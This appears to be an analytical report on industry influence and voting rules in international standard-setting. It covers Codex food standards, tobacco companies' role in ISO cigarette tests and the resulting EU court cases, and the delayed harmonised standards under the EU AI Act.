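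Industry associations can also attend in their own right as non-voting observers. In *Global Governance of Front-of-Pack Nutrition Labelling*, Thow, Jones and colleagues (2019) counted 147 non-governmental organisations among the Codex observers, around 75% of them representing industry. Companies also lobby their own governments, which *Who influences nutrition policy space using international trade and investment agreements?* lists as a route of influence alongside observer status and seats on delegations.

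Control of technical information is harder to see. Berman regards industry's expertise as a benefit, since regulators struggle to keep up with complex, fast-changing products. Often the manufacturer is the only organisation that has tested a product thoroughly. Companies may also know the standards better than officials do. Thow and colleagues interviewed 28 people involved in nutrition labelling. Four who worked in public health described industry representatives telling governments that a health measure breached Codex rules when the legal position was unclear. This is one side's account, because every industry representative the researchers invited declined or did not reply.

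Taking part in standard-setting for years is expensive. Codex took from 2010 to 2023 to revise its standard for follow-up formula, a milk product for older babies and toddlers. The committee met in most years, and working groups met in between. A company with a product at stake can treat the expense as a business cost, but a health charity has to find a donor. Codex set up a trust fund in 2003 to help poorer countries attend, and in 2004 the fund paid for about 90 representatives. Even so, low-income countries made up only about 7% of the delegations at the formula committee between 2015 and 2019.

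Companies can also gain from the choice of which body sets a standard. Drug regulators and makers of patented medicines from the United States, the EU and Japan created their own body, the International Conference on Harmonisation, to agree on the tests that new medicines must pass. Berman reports that regulators later applied its standards to generic drugs, although experts consider this scientifically unjustified for copies of existing medicines. Generic drug makers had to bear the cost but originally had no seat, and a later reform gave them some rights but not equal ones. Industry capture can therefore make a standard too strict, and not only too weak, when the burden of strictness falls on competitors.

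### Infant formula at Codex

The World Health Organization has long considered follow-up formula unnecessary, but sales have grown quickly since the 1980s. The Codex standard for it dates from 1987. New Zealand, a large dairy exporter, proposed revising the standard in 2010.

Industry was heavily represented at the committee's 11 sessions between 2009 and 2019, according to the participant lists. Of the 189 Codex members, 134 attended at least once, but only 37 attended nine or more sessions. Private-sector representatives sat on 30 of those 37 delegations (81%). They made up an average of 73% of the French delegation, 68% of the German one and 59% of the Swiss one. Of the 67 observer organisations, 40 (about 60%) were business associations. Some people switched between representing business and representing government. One delegate attended for a Russian business union in 2016 and for the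 Russian government from 2017 to 2019.

Yet across everyone in the room, representatives of public interests averaged 58% and those of private interests 42%. This weakens the claim that companies simply outnumbered everyone else. However, the 58% includes government officials of every kind, and many of them came from ministries whose job is to promote trade or farming. Boatwright and colleagues separated these groups for the five sessions from 2015 to 2019:

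| Group | Average share of national delegates |
|---|---|
| Non-health ministries, such as agriculture and trade | 37.2% |
| Food industry | 28.5% |
| Health ministries | 21.9% |
| Others, such as academics and embassy staff | 11.3% |
| Civil society groups | 1.1% |

Industry also accounted for 70.8% of the observers. In at least four delegations, the only delegate came from the food industry.

These counts measure only presence. Boatwright and colleagues came closer to measuring influence by recording the positions each delegation argued for. The most contested question was cross-promotion, in which a company gives its products similar names and packaging so that advertising for one also sells the others. Many manufacturers number their formulas 1, 2 and 3, which lets them promote infant formula indirectly in countries that ban advertising for it. Kenya and Tanzania reported that similar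 labels had led families to give babies the wrong product. Opponents of banning cross-promotion answered that Codex had not defined the term and that it could create unnecessary barriers to trade.

The study lists 21 delegations with at least one industry member that took a position on labelling. It classifies 15 of them as taking the commercial side and six as taking the public-health side. Of the 20 listed delegations without an industry member, eight took the commercial side. This pattern is consistent with company advisers swaying their governments, but it does not show that they did, because governments that want to protect dairy exports may both invite companies and oppose strict labels. Switzerland, the home of Nestlé, took the public-health side despite having many private-sector delegates.

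The standard that Codex adopted leaves out the term "cross-promotion," as its opponents wanted, but requires labels that let shoppers tell the products apart. However, nine delegations without industry members, including those of Senegal and Botswana, had been willing to drop the term as a compromise so that work could continue. The outcome is consistent with industry influence but does not prove it.

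A smaller argument, over protein, concerned who would supply the evidence. A footnote in the existing standard required formulas with less protein than the normal minimum to be clinically evaluated. Industry observers wanted to replace "clinically evaluated" with "scientifically substantiated", partly because companies rarely run clinical trials in developing countries. The International Baby Food Action Network, a campaign group, objected that the change would encourage industry-sponsored research. The two-word change could have given manufacturers more control over the information regulators rely on.

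### Nutrition labels on the front of packs

A dispute over nutrition labels is a better test of whether attendance predicts results, because the final text can be compared with what each side wanted. In 2016 the Codex food labelling committee began discussing simple labels for the front of packaged foods. Chile already required warnings such as "high in sugar" in black octagons, and other countries were considering similar rules.

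Boatwright, Lawrence and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Politics of Food Regulation and Public Health*, counted the participants in the committee's five meetings between 2016 and 2023 and analysed 60 documents. Industry made up 16.1% of national delegates, compared with 13.5% for health ministries and 0.9% for civil society groups. Industry's share of observers is 84.2% in the abstract but averages 63.1% in the results section, with intergovernmental organisations at 27.8% and civil society groups at 9.1%. The higher figure may leave out the intergovernmental organisations, though the numbers do not quite match. On either figure, industry made up well over half of the observers.

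Seven industry organisations attended all five meetings, but no civil society organisation did. When the committee met online in 2021, participation rose by about half for most groups but not for civil society, which suggests that travel costs were not the only obstacle. Costa Rica, which co-chaired the drafting group with New Zealand, was one of three countries that at some point sent only industry representatives.

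The guidelines adopted in 2021 went against industry on several points, as *Policy implications of Codex Alimentarius guidelines on nutrition labelling* (Shats, Berasi and colleagues, 2025) explains. Industry's greater numbers therefore did not decide the outcome.

| Issue | What industry groups or their allies wanted | What the final guidelines contain |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings such as "high in sugar" | The EU, 13 other Codex members and six observers opposed them | A definition broad enough to cover them |
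| Legal status | Voluntary labels | Labels "can be voluntary or mandatory" |
| Industry's role in national schemes | Collaboration with government, as in earlier drafts | Government leads and consults industry and others |
| Fairness between foods | An EU proposal that labels be "non-discriminatory" | No such principle |
| Special dietary foods | Exemption from the labels | Formula and some medical foods are exempt, and governments may exempt others |

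Shats and colleagues call the result an important victory for public health and credit better coordination among consumer and health groups. Shats works for UNICEF, which took part in the negotiations, so they are not neutral observers. The guidelines also permit almost any kind of label, including the voluntary ones that companies prefer. Public-health groups were divided on the exemptions, so it is hard to say who won on that issue.

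Still, the loose text was a loss for companies that wanted an international standard to use against mandatory warnings. Shats and colleagues argue that governments can now cite the guidelines when other countries complain about their labels at the WTO, although few governments do so effectively. Boatwright and colleagues are right that industry was overrepresented, but their attendance figures alone would have been a poor predictor of this outcome.

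### Who prevails in ISO, IEC and accounting

Codex publishes its participant lists, so participants are easy to count. ISO and IEC generally don't publish theirs, so the political scientists Tim Büthe and Walter Mattli surveyed companies in several countries and industries for their 2011 book *The New Global Rulers*. The book covers product standards and the work of the International Accounting Standards Board, a private body in London whose financial reporting rules companies use in more than a hundred countries.

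Büthe and Mattli start from the fact that a new international standard rarely costs everyone the same. A company whose products already meet it gains, while its competitors may have to redesign theirs. The companies that benefit tend to be those that learn about a proposal early and can influence the first draft, since later changes are harder to win.

European companies had an advantage over American ones in ISO and IEC because of how each side organised its standards work. A typical European country has one national standards body, which collects the views of its industries and passes information between them and the international bodies. The United States has hundreds of competing standards organisations, which the American National Standards Institute only loosely coordinates. American companies were more likely to hear about proposals late and to disagree among themselves in international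 meetings, so they had less influence than the size of the American economy would suggest.

The pattern was reversed in accounting. The United States had a single dominant body for accounting standards, while European countries had varied arrangements and less experience of writing such rules through private bodies. The Americans were better informed and presented a single position.

The comparison is persuasive because the same countries did well in one field and badly in the other, so market size cannot explain both results. But the surveys measure how much influence companies thought they had, not how drafts changed. They also tell us more about which companies prevail than about whether industry prevails over the public, since a German manufacturer may win an argument with an American one when neither represents the people who use the product.

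### How tobacco companies shaped a cigarette test

The strongest evidence that industry has changed the text of standards comes from cigarette testing. American lawsuits settled in 1998 forced tobacco companies to release internal documents, some of which describe how the companies worked inside ISO.

Laboratories measure tar and nicotine by having a machine smoke the cigarette. The traditional ISO machine takes a 35-millilitre puff once a minute. Most filters have tiny holes, which the machine leaves open, so air enters and dilutes the smoke. Smokers cover some of these holes with their fingers and lips, and they can take bigger or more frequent puffs, so they inhale more tar and nicotine than the machine measures.

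CORESTA, a research association dominated by tobacco companies, did much of the technical work for ISO's tobacco committee. In 1993 J. B. Boder, a researcher at Philip Morris, told a senior manager that the ISO committee was about 80% industry. Boder recommended doing all the technical work in CORESTA "and then have it endorsed by ISO". Apart from two members of the secretariat, only seven of the 52 people at the committee's 1995 meeting identified themselves as representing a national standards body.

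CORESTA also tried to keep outsiders away from the early work. When government laboratories wanted to help develop a test for hand-rolled cigarettes, its 1996 minutes record a proposal to invite them only after CORESTA had settled the method and was ready to validate it. In 1997 ISO approved a method for measuring nicotine in air that was technically the same as one of CORESTA's, so the industry supplied the content of an international standard as well as taking part in the process.

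The EU had decided to limit tar to 15 milligrams per cigarette, but European Marlboros measured about 15.5 under the old test method. Philip Morris spent three years working to harmonise different countries' test methods. According to a 1993 memo by Manuel Bourlas, one of its executives, the new ISO method lowered the reading to about 14.5 milligrams, within the limit, and "no product change ever took place".

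The company had reasons to prefer an international forum. According to a 1990 document, national authorities often lacked technical experts or were under pressure from anti-smoking groups, but governments would often accept a "precooked" solution unchanged if a credible international organisation offered it.

*The Development and Significance of Standards for Smoking-Machine Methodology* (Baker, 2014) disputes the conclusions that critics drew from these documents. In the paper, written in 2001 and published by a tobacco research institute, Baker accuses the critics of quoting company memos selectively. He points out that the Federal Trade Commission, a US government agency, specified the first machine standard in 1966, three years before CORESTA published its own. National methods then differed enough to change tar readings by about 10%, and the 1991 ISO method removed these differences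 after comparisons between laboratories. Baker adds that the readings were only meant to compare cigarettes under identical conditions, not to predict what a smoker inhales.

Baker is right that tobacco companies did not invent machine smoking. The harmonisation could have been technically sound and still served Philip Morris, which wanted lower readings from unchanged cigarettes. If the test was never meant to predict what smokers inhale, it is a poor basis for a law meant to protect their health.

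The companies knew about the weakness and could act on it when it benefited a competitor. British American Tobacco sold a brand called Barclay as a 1-milligram cigarette, but the reading rose to 5 milligrams when the air channels in its filter were blocked. Philip Morris objected that the standard test did not suit this design, and the two companies argued over it at ISO meetings from 1985. In 1989 they agreed that CORESTA would develop a new test for such filters without changing the measurements for ordinary ones.

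### From ISO method to binding law

EU law makes the ISO methods mandatory. The Tobacco Products Directive of 2014 limits each cigarette to 10 milligrams of tar, 1 milligram of nicotine and 10 milligrams of carbon monoxide. Like the 2001 directive it replaced, it names the ISO standards that laboratories must use to measure them, which gives an otherwise voluntary test influenced by industry the strongest category of legal force.

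The Dutch public health institute later tested cigarettes with the filter holes covered and found tar levels up to 26 times the "official norm", according to DutchNews.nl (2022). That norm is presumably the ISO reading for the same brand, because 26 times the legal limit would be an implausible 260 milligrams. TabakNee's *So the tobacco industry can just keep on cheating?* (2026), an article on an anti-smoking campaign's website, puts real emissions at two to three times the ISO readings on average.

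In 2018 the Dutch foundation Stichting Rookpreventie Jeugd, which campaigns against youth smoking, and 14 other organisations asked the Dutch food safety authority to take non-compliant filter cigarettes off the market. They wanted it to use the "Canadian Intense" method, which covers the holes in the filter and takes larger, more frequent puffs. The authority refused, and a court in Rotterdam referred the case to the EU's Court of Justice as C-160/20.

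The Court upheld the directive in February 2022. Its press release, the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Filter cigarettes* (2022), sets out the main findings:

- The directive allows only the ISO methods for checking the limits.
- Legislators may refer to a private standard without publishing its text in the Official Journal, as long as the reference is clear.
- The tobacco industry's participation at ISO does not by itself invalidate the directive. The WHO's tobacco treaty requires governments to protect health policy from the industry's interests, but it does not forbid all industry participation.
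- Studies that appeared after the EU adopted the directive in April 2014 cannot be used to challenge its validity.
- The unpublished ISO standards bind companies, which can obtain them through national standards bodies, but not the general public.

The Court held only that the companies' involvement was not enough by itself to overturn the law. It did not find that they had behaved properly or that the test was good. A campaigner would presumably need to show that industry interests had influenced policy, which is much harder for an outsider to prove.

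The finding about the public gave the foundation another chance. If the ISO methods did not bind the foundation, the national court had to decide whether they measured what a cigarette releases when someone smokes it as intended. The Rotterdam court ruled that they did not, because they took too little account of smokers covering part of the filter. The Dutch authorities and several tobacco companies appealed, and the appeal tribunal sent further questions to Luxembourg.

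The foundation lost that stage of the case on 21 April 2026, in the same judgment that gave the public a right to free access to the ISO methods. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Harmful substances emitted by filter cigarettes* (2026), the EU has to pay for that access. But because the foundation had already seen the standards, it could not demand a different test on the ground that the EU had not published them. TabakNee says the foundation had consulted them in the library of the Dutch standards institute for the case.

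TabakNee suggests that someone who has not read the standards might do better. The operative part of the Court of Justice of the European Union's judgment in *Nederlandse Voedsel- en Warenautoriteit and Others* (2026) leaves some room for this argument, because it covers only individuals who "have had access" to the text. But the argument would become very weak once the EU provides the free access that the Court requires.

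The case has gone back to the Dutch tribunal for a final judgment, and TabakNee does not expect that judgment to differ much from the Court's ruling. The campaigners now want the European Commission to act. The directive allows the Commission to change the measurement methods in response to scientific developments or new international standards. In 2018, ISO published a more intense smoking method, with the filter holes covered.

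## How voting and consensus affect how strict a standard is

Even without industry influence, a standards body has to combine many countries' preferences into one text. A common worry is that consensus produces a rule only as strict as the least demanding participant will accept. Drugs that make farm animals grow faster are a good test, because governments have fought over them at Codex for decades and have sometimes resorted to voting.

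### An illustration with five countries

Suppose five countries are negotiating a safety standard, with strictness measured from 0 to 10. Their own laws have strictness levels of 1, 2, 4, 6 and 9, and no country will accept a standard stricter than its own law. If all five have to agree, the result is 1, because the first country rejects anything stricter. If a simple majority is enough, the standard can be as strict as 4, since the countries at 4, 6 and 9 will all vote for it.

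This reasoning assumes that a loose standard doesn't harm a strict country, because the country at 9 can agree to a standard of 1 and keep its own law. But if the standard has legal weight in trade disputes, exporters can use it to challenge that law. If the country at 9 therefore prefers no standard to one looser than its own law, it will reject everything below 9. The other four reject 9, so under consensus no standard is adopted.

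A majority can still pass a standard, but a looser one than before. Without the country at 9, a standard of 4 has only two supporters, so the strictest standard that can pass is 2. If the country at 6 comes to the same view, the strictest drops to 1.

| Countries that prefer no standard to a looser one | Unanimity | Two-thirds majority | Simple majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| The country at 9 | No standard | 1 | 2 |
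| The countries at 6 and 9 | No standard | No standard | 1 |

### The hormone votes of 1991 and 1995

Before the WTO existed, strict countries had little reason to block a Codex standard. According to *Scientification of Politics or Politicization of Science* (Lin, 2013), governments that disliked a draft would let it pass and declare that they did not intend to follow it.

That began to change while trade negotiators were drafting the WTO agreements. In July 1991 Codex voted not to set residue limits for four growth hormones, although its scientific advisers had found them safe under specified conditions. The Dutch delegation, speaking for the European Community, argued that there was no compelling need for the hormones and that consumers were worried about them. *Implications of the Hormone Controversy for International Food Safety Standards*, published in Resources that October, points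 out that the draft trade agreement already named Codex as a source of scientific advice. European governments could therefore foresee that exporters would use a Codex limit to challenge their ban.

The Codex Alimentarius Commission considered the hormones again in July 1995, six months after the SPS Agreement took effect. According to its report of the session, Spain, on behalf of the EU countries, proposed waiting for a scientific conference later that year. The motion failed by 31 votes to 28, with five abstentions. At the request of the United States, the Commission then held a secret ballot and adopted limits for five hormones by 33 votes to 29, with seven abstentions. Two switched votes would have produced a tie. The limits became the benchmark in the litigation over the EU's ban on hormone-treated beef.

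At the same session, Spain also moved to postpone limits for bovine somatotropin, a hormone that makes cows produce more milk. This time the motion passed, by 33 votes to 31. Countries did not vote in fixed blocs. The roll calls show that the United Kingdom voted to postpone the limits for growth hormones but not those for the milk hormone, while South Korea did the reverse. The milk hormone limits then stayed at step 8, the last step before adoption. Twenty years later the Commission again failed to agree on them, according to DairyReporter's *Consensus not reached by Codex on rBST standard* (2015).

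### Ractopamine, 2004 to 2012

Ractopamine is a feed additive that makes pigs and cattle put on more muscle and less fat. Farmers use it shortly before slaughter, with no waiting period for residues to clear. In 1993 JECFA, the expert committee that advises Codex, found too little evidence to set a safe daily intake. In 2004 it set one and recommended residue limits, relying partly on a study of the human heart sponsored by the manufacturer, Eli Lilly. It confirmed its conclusions in 2006, and again in 2010 after reviewing new data from China.

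In 2009 the EU's food safety agency strongly criticised the data and methods behind the safe intake, but the EU had already objected on legal grounds. In 2007 it told the Codex committee on veterinary drugs that it could not support the limits because its own law did not allow such drugs for growth promotion, according to the American Institute in Taiwan (2012), which represents American interests there. A Codex limit would not have obliged the EU to authorise the drug, so this objection makes more sense if the EU expected the limit to weaken its ban.

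The Commission first held the limits at step 8 in the summer of 2008, as USMEF's *Codex Alimentarius Ractopamine MRLs Held at Step 8* (2008) reports. It held them there again in each of the next three years. In 2011 China argued that it and the EU produced 70% of the world's pork and ate an even larger share, so a standard without their support would damage Codex's credibility. Delegates then voted 68 to 59, with nine abstentions, not to hold a vote on the limits.

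In July 2012 Ghana asked for a vote on adopting the limits. The EU asked for a secret ballot, although the European Community's observer had complained about the one in 1995. USDA's *Delegate's Report, 35th Session of the Codex Alimentarius Commission* (2012) lists votes of 92 to 41 for secrecy, 68 to 64 for going ahead, and 69 to 67 for adoption. If one country had changed sides, the final vote would have been a tie. Seven countries abstained from it, according to WHO's *UN food safety body sets limits on veterinary growth promoting drug* (2012).

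The new limits were 10 parts per billion (ppb) in muscle, 40 in liver and 90 in kidney. The American limits for muscle were 30 ppb for beef and 50 ppb for pork, according to Food Safety News' *Codex Adopts Ractopamine Limits for Beef and Pork*. The United States had therefore campaigned for a standard three to five times stricter than its own law. It probably gave up little, because Taiwan's tests had found residues in American beef well within the proposed limits, according to the American Institute in Taiwan.

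The lowest-common-denominator argument assumes that governments bargain over how strict a standard should be. This outcome does not fit that argument, because JECFA had recommended the numbers and the governments were deciding whether to adopt them. In such cases the voting rule mainly determines whether there is a standard. The argument fits better when delegates can keep loosening the wording until everyone accepts it, as they did with the Codex guidelines on nutrition labels.

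### What importers did after the vote

Alemanno and Capodieci (2012), in *Testing the Limits of Global Food Governance*, expected another endless transatlantic dispute and thought the WTO would probably rule against countries that banned ractopamine. But in October 2025 the National Pork Producers Council, the American pork lobby, was still asking its government to negotiate an end to the bans. Its submission, *Request for Comments on Significant Foreign Trade Barriers* (2025), lets readers check what happened in the four markets that American officials had complained about in 2011.

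| Market | Response to the Codex limits |
|---|---|
| EU | Kept its ban |
| China | Kept its ban. It promised the United States a risk assessment in their 2020 trade deal but had not carried one out |
| Thailand | Had still not set any limits |
| Taiwan | Moved to allow residues in beef in August 2012, and set limits for pork in 2021 |

Only Taiwan changed its rules, and the Codex vote cannot fully explain why. Taiwan had notified the WTO of the same limits in 2007, five years before Codex adopted them, and was under direct American pressure. When Taiwan opened its market to pork containing residues, it also required country-of-origin labels. The pork lobby blames the labels for lower sales, though it would benefit from their removal.

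South Korea has moved further from Codex. In January 2024 it stopped accepting Codex limits for veterinary drugs in meat, and it now applies only its own. Where it has set no limit, it allows no detectable residue of growth promoters.

EU ministers confirmed their ban in October 2012, and the pig-industry website 3tres3 (2012) reproduced their conclusions. An earlier draft of the conclusions, the Council of the European Union's *Follow up to the adoption of a standard setting maximum residual levels* (2012), also proposed letting Codex drop work early when consensus looked impossible, or suspend it at step 8. Some delegations wanted to require a large majority for any vote. The version on 3tres3 contains none of these proposals.

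### Zilpaterol and the size of the majority

The next dispute was over zilpaterol, a similar drug for cattle. In 2012 the EU and others opposed asking JECFA to assess it, arguing that this would waste time because the EU would block consensus anyway. The American delegation objected to judging a drug before scientists had assessed it, and the assessment went ahead on the advice of an FAO lawyer. A country that prefers no standard has good reason to oppose the assessment itself, because a favourable result makes its position harder to defend.

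In 2022, the Commission's members voted to advance the limits but refused to change the rules to allow adoption at the same session (University of Reading, 2022). The following year, the United Kingdom proposed a footnote saying that trade in meat from treated cattle should require mutual agreement between the countries concerned (Leprêtre, 2024). China supported it. The FAO and WHO legal offices generally advised against such footnotes, and some delegations feared that this one would create second-class standards. The proposal failed, and the Commission adopted the limits by 88 votes to 49.

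| Limits adopted by vote | For | Against | Abstained | Share in favour, excluding abstentions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth hormones, 1995 | 33 | 29 | 7 | 53% |
| Ractopamine, 2012 | 69 | 67 | 7 | 51% |
| Zilpaterol, 2023 | 88 | 49 | 11 | 64% |

None of the three would have passed if Codex had required a two-thirds majority, as ISO does. Such a rule would have protected the EU and China from limits they opposed, but it would also have left other countries without any international limit.

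### Whether the WTO link politicised Codex

*The Ractopamine Dispute in the Codex Alimentarius Commission* (Burkard, 2012) describes early Codex as a club of senior food safety officials who worked by consensus. Burkard argues that after 1995, the prospect of trade disputes overshadowed its work and it increasingly decided by majority vote, which could undermine its legitimacy. Lin similarly argues that governments now judge a draft by its likely effect on their trade. Lin also says the chair has considerable power, because no clear rule defines consensus and WTO judges do not review how Codex reached its decision.

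The 1995 session provides some early evidence for this view. France reserved its position on several standards for cereals and pulses because their optional provisions could become a reference for the WTO. Members also complained that they had too little time to debate texts that now mattered more. Turnout also rose, from 69 countries in the hormones vote to 143 in the ractopamine vote, though Codex had also gained members.

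Supporters of the ractopamine vote reply that politics had held up the standard. After the 2011 deadlock, USTR protested that JECFA had confirmed the drug's safety three times and that some members were blocking the limits for reasons outside Codex's mandate. It added that countries without the resources for their own assessments depend on Codex. *Codex Alimentarius Breaks Deadlock on Veterinary Medicines* (2012), a statement from the drug makers' federation HealthforAnimals, welcomed the vote as a proper use of the rules once consensus had failed. On this view, requiring consensus lets countries that have banned a drug at home veto a scientifically sound limit for everyone else.

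Consumers International drew the opposite conclusion from the same vote, saying trade concerns were "trumping science". In 2023 China called the zilpaterol vote a "failure of Codex", according to Food Safety News' *Codex adopts standards on E. coli, remote audits and growth promoter* (2023).

Supporters of zilpaterol have a good argument against an unlimited veto, since JECFA had done the assessment that Codex asked for and opponents brought no new evidence against it. But a finding that residues are safe does not settle whether a country should want growth promoters in its food supply, and the EU also objected on grounds of animal welfare. A majority vote would matter less if the losing side could ignore the result. Supporters pointed out that opponents could still "abstain from acceptance", but that option has offered little protection since 1995.

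Alemanno and Capodieci ask whether a standard that passed as narrowly as the one on ractopamine should count as much as one adopted by consensus. Under the SPS Agreement, both count equally. The EU argued in 3tres3's *Statement by the EU on ractopamine* (2012) that universal standards need universal acceptance. That is a reasonable ambition for Codex, but requiring it would give every large importer a veto.

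However, the claim that Codex increasingly decides by voting looks too strong. The session that voted on zilpaterol adopted all the other texts presented for final approval. The conflict has been worst over growth promoters, where large exporters allow a product that large importers ban. The 1991 vote also shows that political disagreement predates the WTO, although the prospect of a trade agreement may already have intensified it.

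### The one-sided burden

Trade law requires countries to justify rules that are stricter than an international standard, but rarely rules that are laxer. The Codex limits for ractopamine exposed the EU's ban to challenge but put no pressure on the United States, whose limit for pork was five times as high.

Earthjustice's *European Ban on Hormone-Treated Beef Violates World Trade Organization*, written after the first ruling on the beef ban, objected that the WTO had put the burden on Europe. The ruling on appeal lightened that burden, but an imbalance remains because exporters choose which laws to challenge.

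The same imbalance affects negotiations over new standards. A loose standard creates a legal risk for an importing country with strict rules. An exporting country risks losing sales if the standard is strict, because importers then have a lawful reason to reject its goods. Each side may therefore prefer no standard to one that favours the other, which leaves less room for agreement than the five-country example suggests.

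The pressure on strict countries has limits. The EU, China and Thailand resisted the ractopamine standard for more than a decade. The imbalance probably matters more for smaller countries that depend on a large exporter for trade or security, as Taiwan does on the United States.

### When standards raise protection

Even a moderate international standard can be an improvement for a country with weak rules or none. In the zilpaterol debate, several developing countries said they did not allow the drug but wanted a Codex limit so they could control imported meat. Others hoped the limit would let their own farmers use the drug and export the meat, so support for a limit was not always about consumer protection.

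The case is clearer for contaminants. The same 2023 session set maximum levels for lead in ready-to-eat meals for infants and for aflatoxins (toxins from mould) in dried chili and nutmeg. A government without its own limits could now adopt these, and they would be presumed consistent with WTO rules. Agreement is also easier to reach because producers don't add lead to baby food to increase profits, although they may still object to the cost of removing it.

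Protection can also rise because exporters adopt the rules of their strictest large market. The political scientist David Vogel called this the "California effect", after the state whose tough limits on car emissions spread elsewhere. In 2019 Tyson Foods and JBS, two of the largest American pork processors, told farmers to stop giving ractopamine to the pigs they supplied, while China was buying more foreign pork. The stricter practice came from China's ban, not from the Codex limit, which would have allowed some residue.

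How much people in other countries benefit depends on how exporters organise production. The draft EU conclusions of 2012 asked exporting countries to keep a separate supply chain, free of the drug ractopamine, for meat going to Europe, which would change only what Europeans eat. A processor that refuses all pigs treated with the drug also changes what it sells to Americans, even though American law still allows it.

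## The EU AI Act as the first large test for AI standards

Whereas the WTO gave legal weight to existing food standards, the EU's AI Act, in force since 1 August 2024, attaches legal consequences to AI standards that did not exist when it took effect. A committee has been struggling to write them ever since.

The Act sorts AI systems by risk. It bans some uses, such as certain kinds of social scoring, and places few or no requirements on most others, such as spam filters. High-risk systems fall in between, and include some that help decide who gets a job, a loan or a place at a school. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* (2025) cites an estimate that high-risk systems make up 10–15% of all AI. Most of the Act's detailed duties fall on the providers of these systems, meaning the companies that develop them or sell them under their own name.

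### What Articles 40 and 41 provide

Article 40 extends the presumption of conformity to high-risk AI systems that follow cited harmonised standards. It also obliges the Commission to request standards for all the requirements on high-risk systems, and requires the people who write those standards to seek a balanced representation of interests.

Article 41 contains the fallback, under which the Commission may write common specifications itself. It must first have requested a standard, and one of these things must have gone wrong:

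- no European standards body accepted the request
- the standard missed its deadline
- the standard does not deal adequately with fundamental rights
- the standard does not comply with the request.

The Commission can adopt common specifications only if it also has no suitable standard to cite and expects none within a reasonable period. A provider that follows common specifications gets the same presumption of conformity as one that follows a harmonised standard. But a provider that does not follow them must justify that its own solution is at least equivalent, which makes common specifications harder to avoid than harmonised standards.

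The presumption gives providers of high-risk systems more legal certainty, and for some systems, following a standard can also remove the need for an outside assessment. For most high-risk uses, such as hiring or credit scoring, the provider assesses its own system whether or not it has followed a standard. *Harmonised Standards and Conformity Assessments in the AI Act*, a policy paper from the Weizenbaum Institute in Berlin, warns that this light procedure may weaken oversight and the protection of fundamental rights. The main exception is biometric systems, such as face recognition, which the provider can assess itself only if it has applied harmonised standards or common specifications in full. Otherwise, an outside body must assess the system.

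### The request and the committee

In May 2023, more than a year before the Act became law, the European Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for standards on ten subjects: risk management, data quality, logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity, quality management and conformity assessment. The Commission left out ETSI, the telecommunications standards body, reportedly because American and Chinese companies had become dominant there. In 2025, the Commission replaced the request with one based on the final Act.

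Article 10 of the AI Act requires training data to be sufficiently representative, and Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy. Article 9 requires the risk that remains after a provider has taken precautions to be "acceptable". A company selling software that ranks job applicants cannot tell from these words how many older applicants its data should include, or how often the software may misjudge them.

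The job of working this out went to Joint Technical Committee 21 (JTC 21), which CEN and CENELEC had set up in June 2021. It has five working groups, whose members come from the national standards bodies. Working Group 2 handles risk management, quality management and conformity assessment. Its convenor comes from Small Business Standards, an EU-funded association that represents small firms.

Commission officials have followed this committee unusually closely. Seven had registered as observers by February 2026, and a year earlier about a dozen had reviewed every draft. According to the Commission, the reviewers found problems with the level of detail in the technical requirements, how the standards fitted together, and their structure and scope. Under their checklist, a standard had to leave no room for arbitrary choices and describe tests that others could reproduce. Its requirements should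 concern a product's design and properties, not the competence or resources of the company that makes it.

### Why the Commission did not accept ISO/IEC 42001

Europe could have filled one of the gaps most quickly by adopting an international standard, as it did with ISO 12100 for machinery. Article 17 of the Act requires providers of high-risk systems to have a quality management system, and in December 2023 ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 42001, a management-system standard for AI. An organisation that follows it adopts an AI policy, assesses its risks, assigns responsibilities, audits itself and corrects the problems it finds. Independent certifiers can then certify the organisation.

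The European Commission concluded that ISO/IEC 42001 was unsuitable for Article 17, because "risk" has a different meaning in the standard than in the Act and the management system has a different aim in each. Its *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) explains that ISO addresses risk to the organisation, whereas the Act addresses risk to people's health, safety and fundamental rights.

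Suppose software for ranking job applicants wrongly rejects some older people. If few of them find out, the seller may face little risk of lawsuits or lost customers. Under the Act, the harm to the applicants still counts. The Commission's summary overstates the contrast with ISO/IEC 42001, which does call for organisations to assess how their AI affects individuals and society. But the standard leaves them considerable freedom to decide what to do about the results.

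JTC 21 therefore wrote its own standard, EN 18286. BSI (2026), the British national standards body, compared Article 17 with existing standards and found that ISO/IEC 42001 did not cover several of the article's requirements at all.

| Subject | ISO/IEC 42001 | Article 17, which EN 18286 follows |
|---|---|---|
| Who it is for | Any organisation that develops, provides or uses AI | Providers of high-risk AI systems |
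| Plan for complying with the Act | Not covered | Required |
| Managing data | Controls that the organisation can select | Required |
| Monitoring after sale | The organisation evaluates its own performance | The provider monitors how the system performs in use |
| Reporting serious incidents | Not covered | Required |
| Communicating with authorities | Not covered | Required |

BSI adds that EN 18286 does not replace the international standard, ISO/IEC 42001. BSI has some interest in saying so because it sells certification to that standard, but the two do serve different purposes. A company in Canada or Japan with no European customers has little use for a standard built around Article 17.

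EN 18286 is a management-system standard, and it does not set a maximum error rate or a limit on bias. The Commission prefers requirements on products, but the Act requires a management system in this case. Sebastian Hallensleben, who chaired JTC 21, told Corporate Europe Observatory that standards bodies tend to focus on processes, which makes outcomes harder to enforce. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, who spent a long time in standard-setting, said that a company can meet every requirement and the harm may still be there.

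### Missed deadlines and a postponed law

The original request gave CEN and CENELEC less than two years, until April 2025, to write the standards, although European standards take six years on average. JTC 21 missed that deadline and a later one in August 2025. Most of the high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, so providers risked having to comply without any standards.

In mid-October 2025 the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC adopted what they called an exceptional package to have the standards ready by the last quarter of 2026. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, a small group of already active experts would finish six of the most delayed drafts. Each draft would then go to the working groups for information and final comments, and after that to the enquiry, which is a public consultation and a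 vote by national members. If the result was positive, the draft would skip the second and final vote. JTC 21 would deal with any comments from the enquiry in the next version of the standard.

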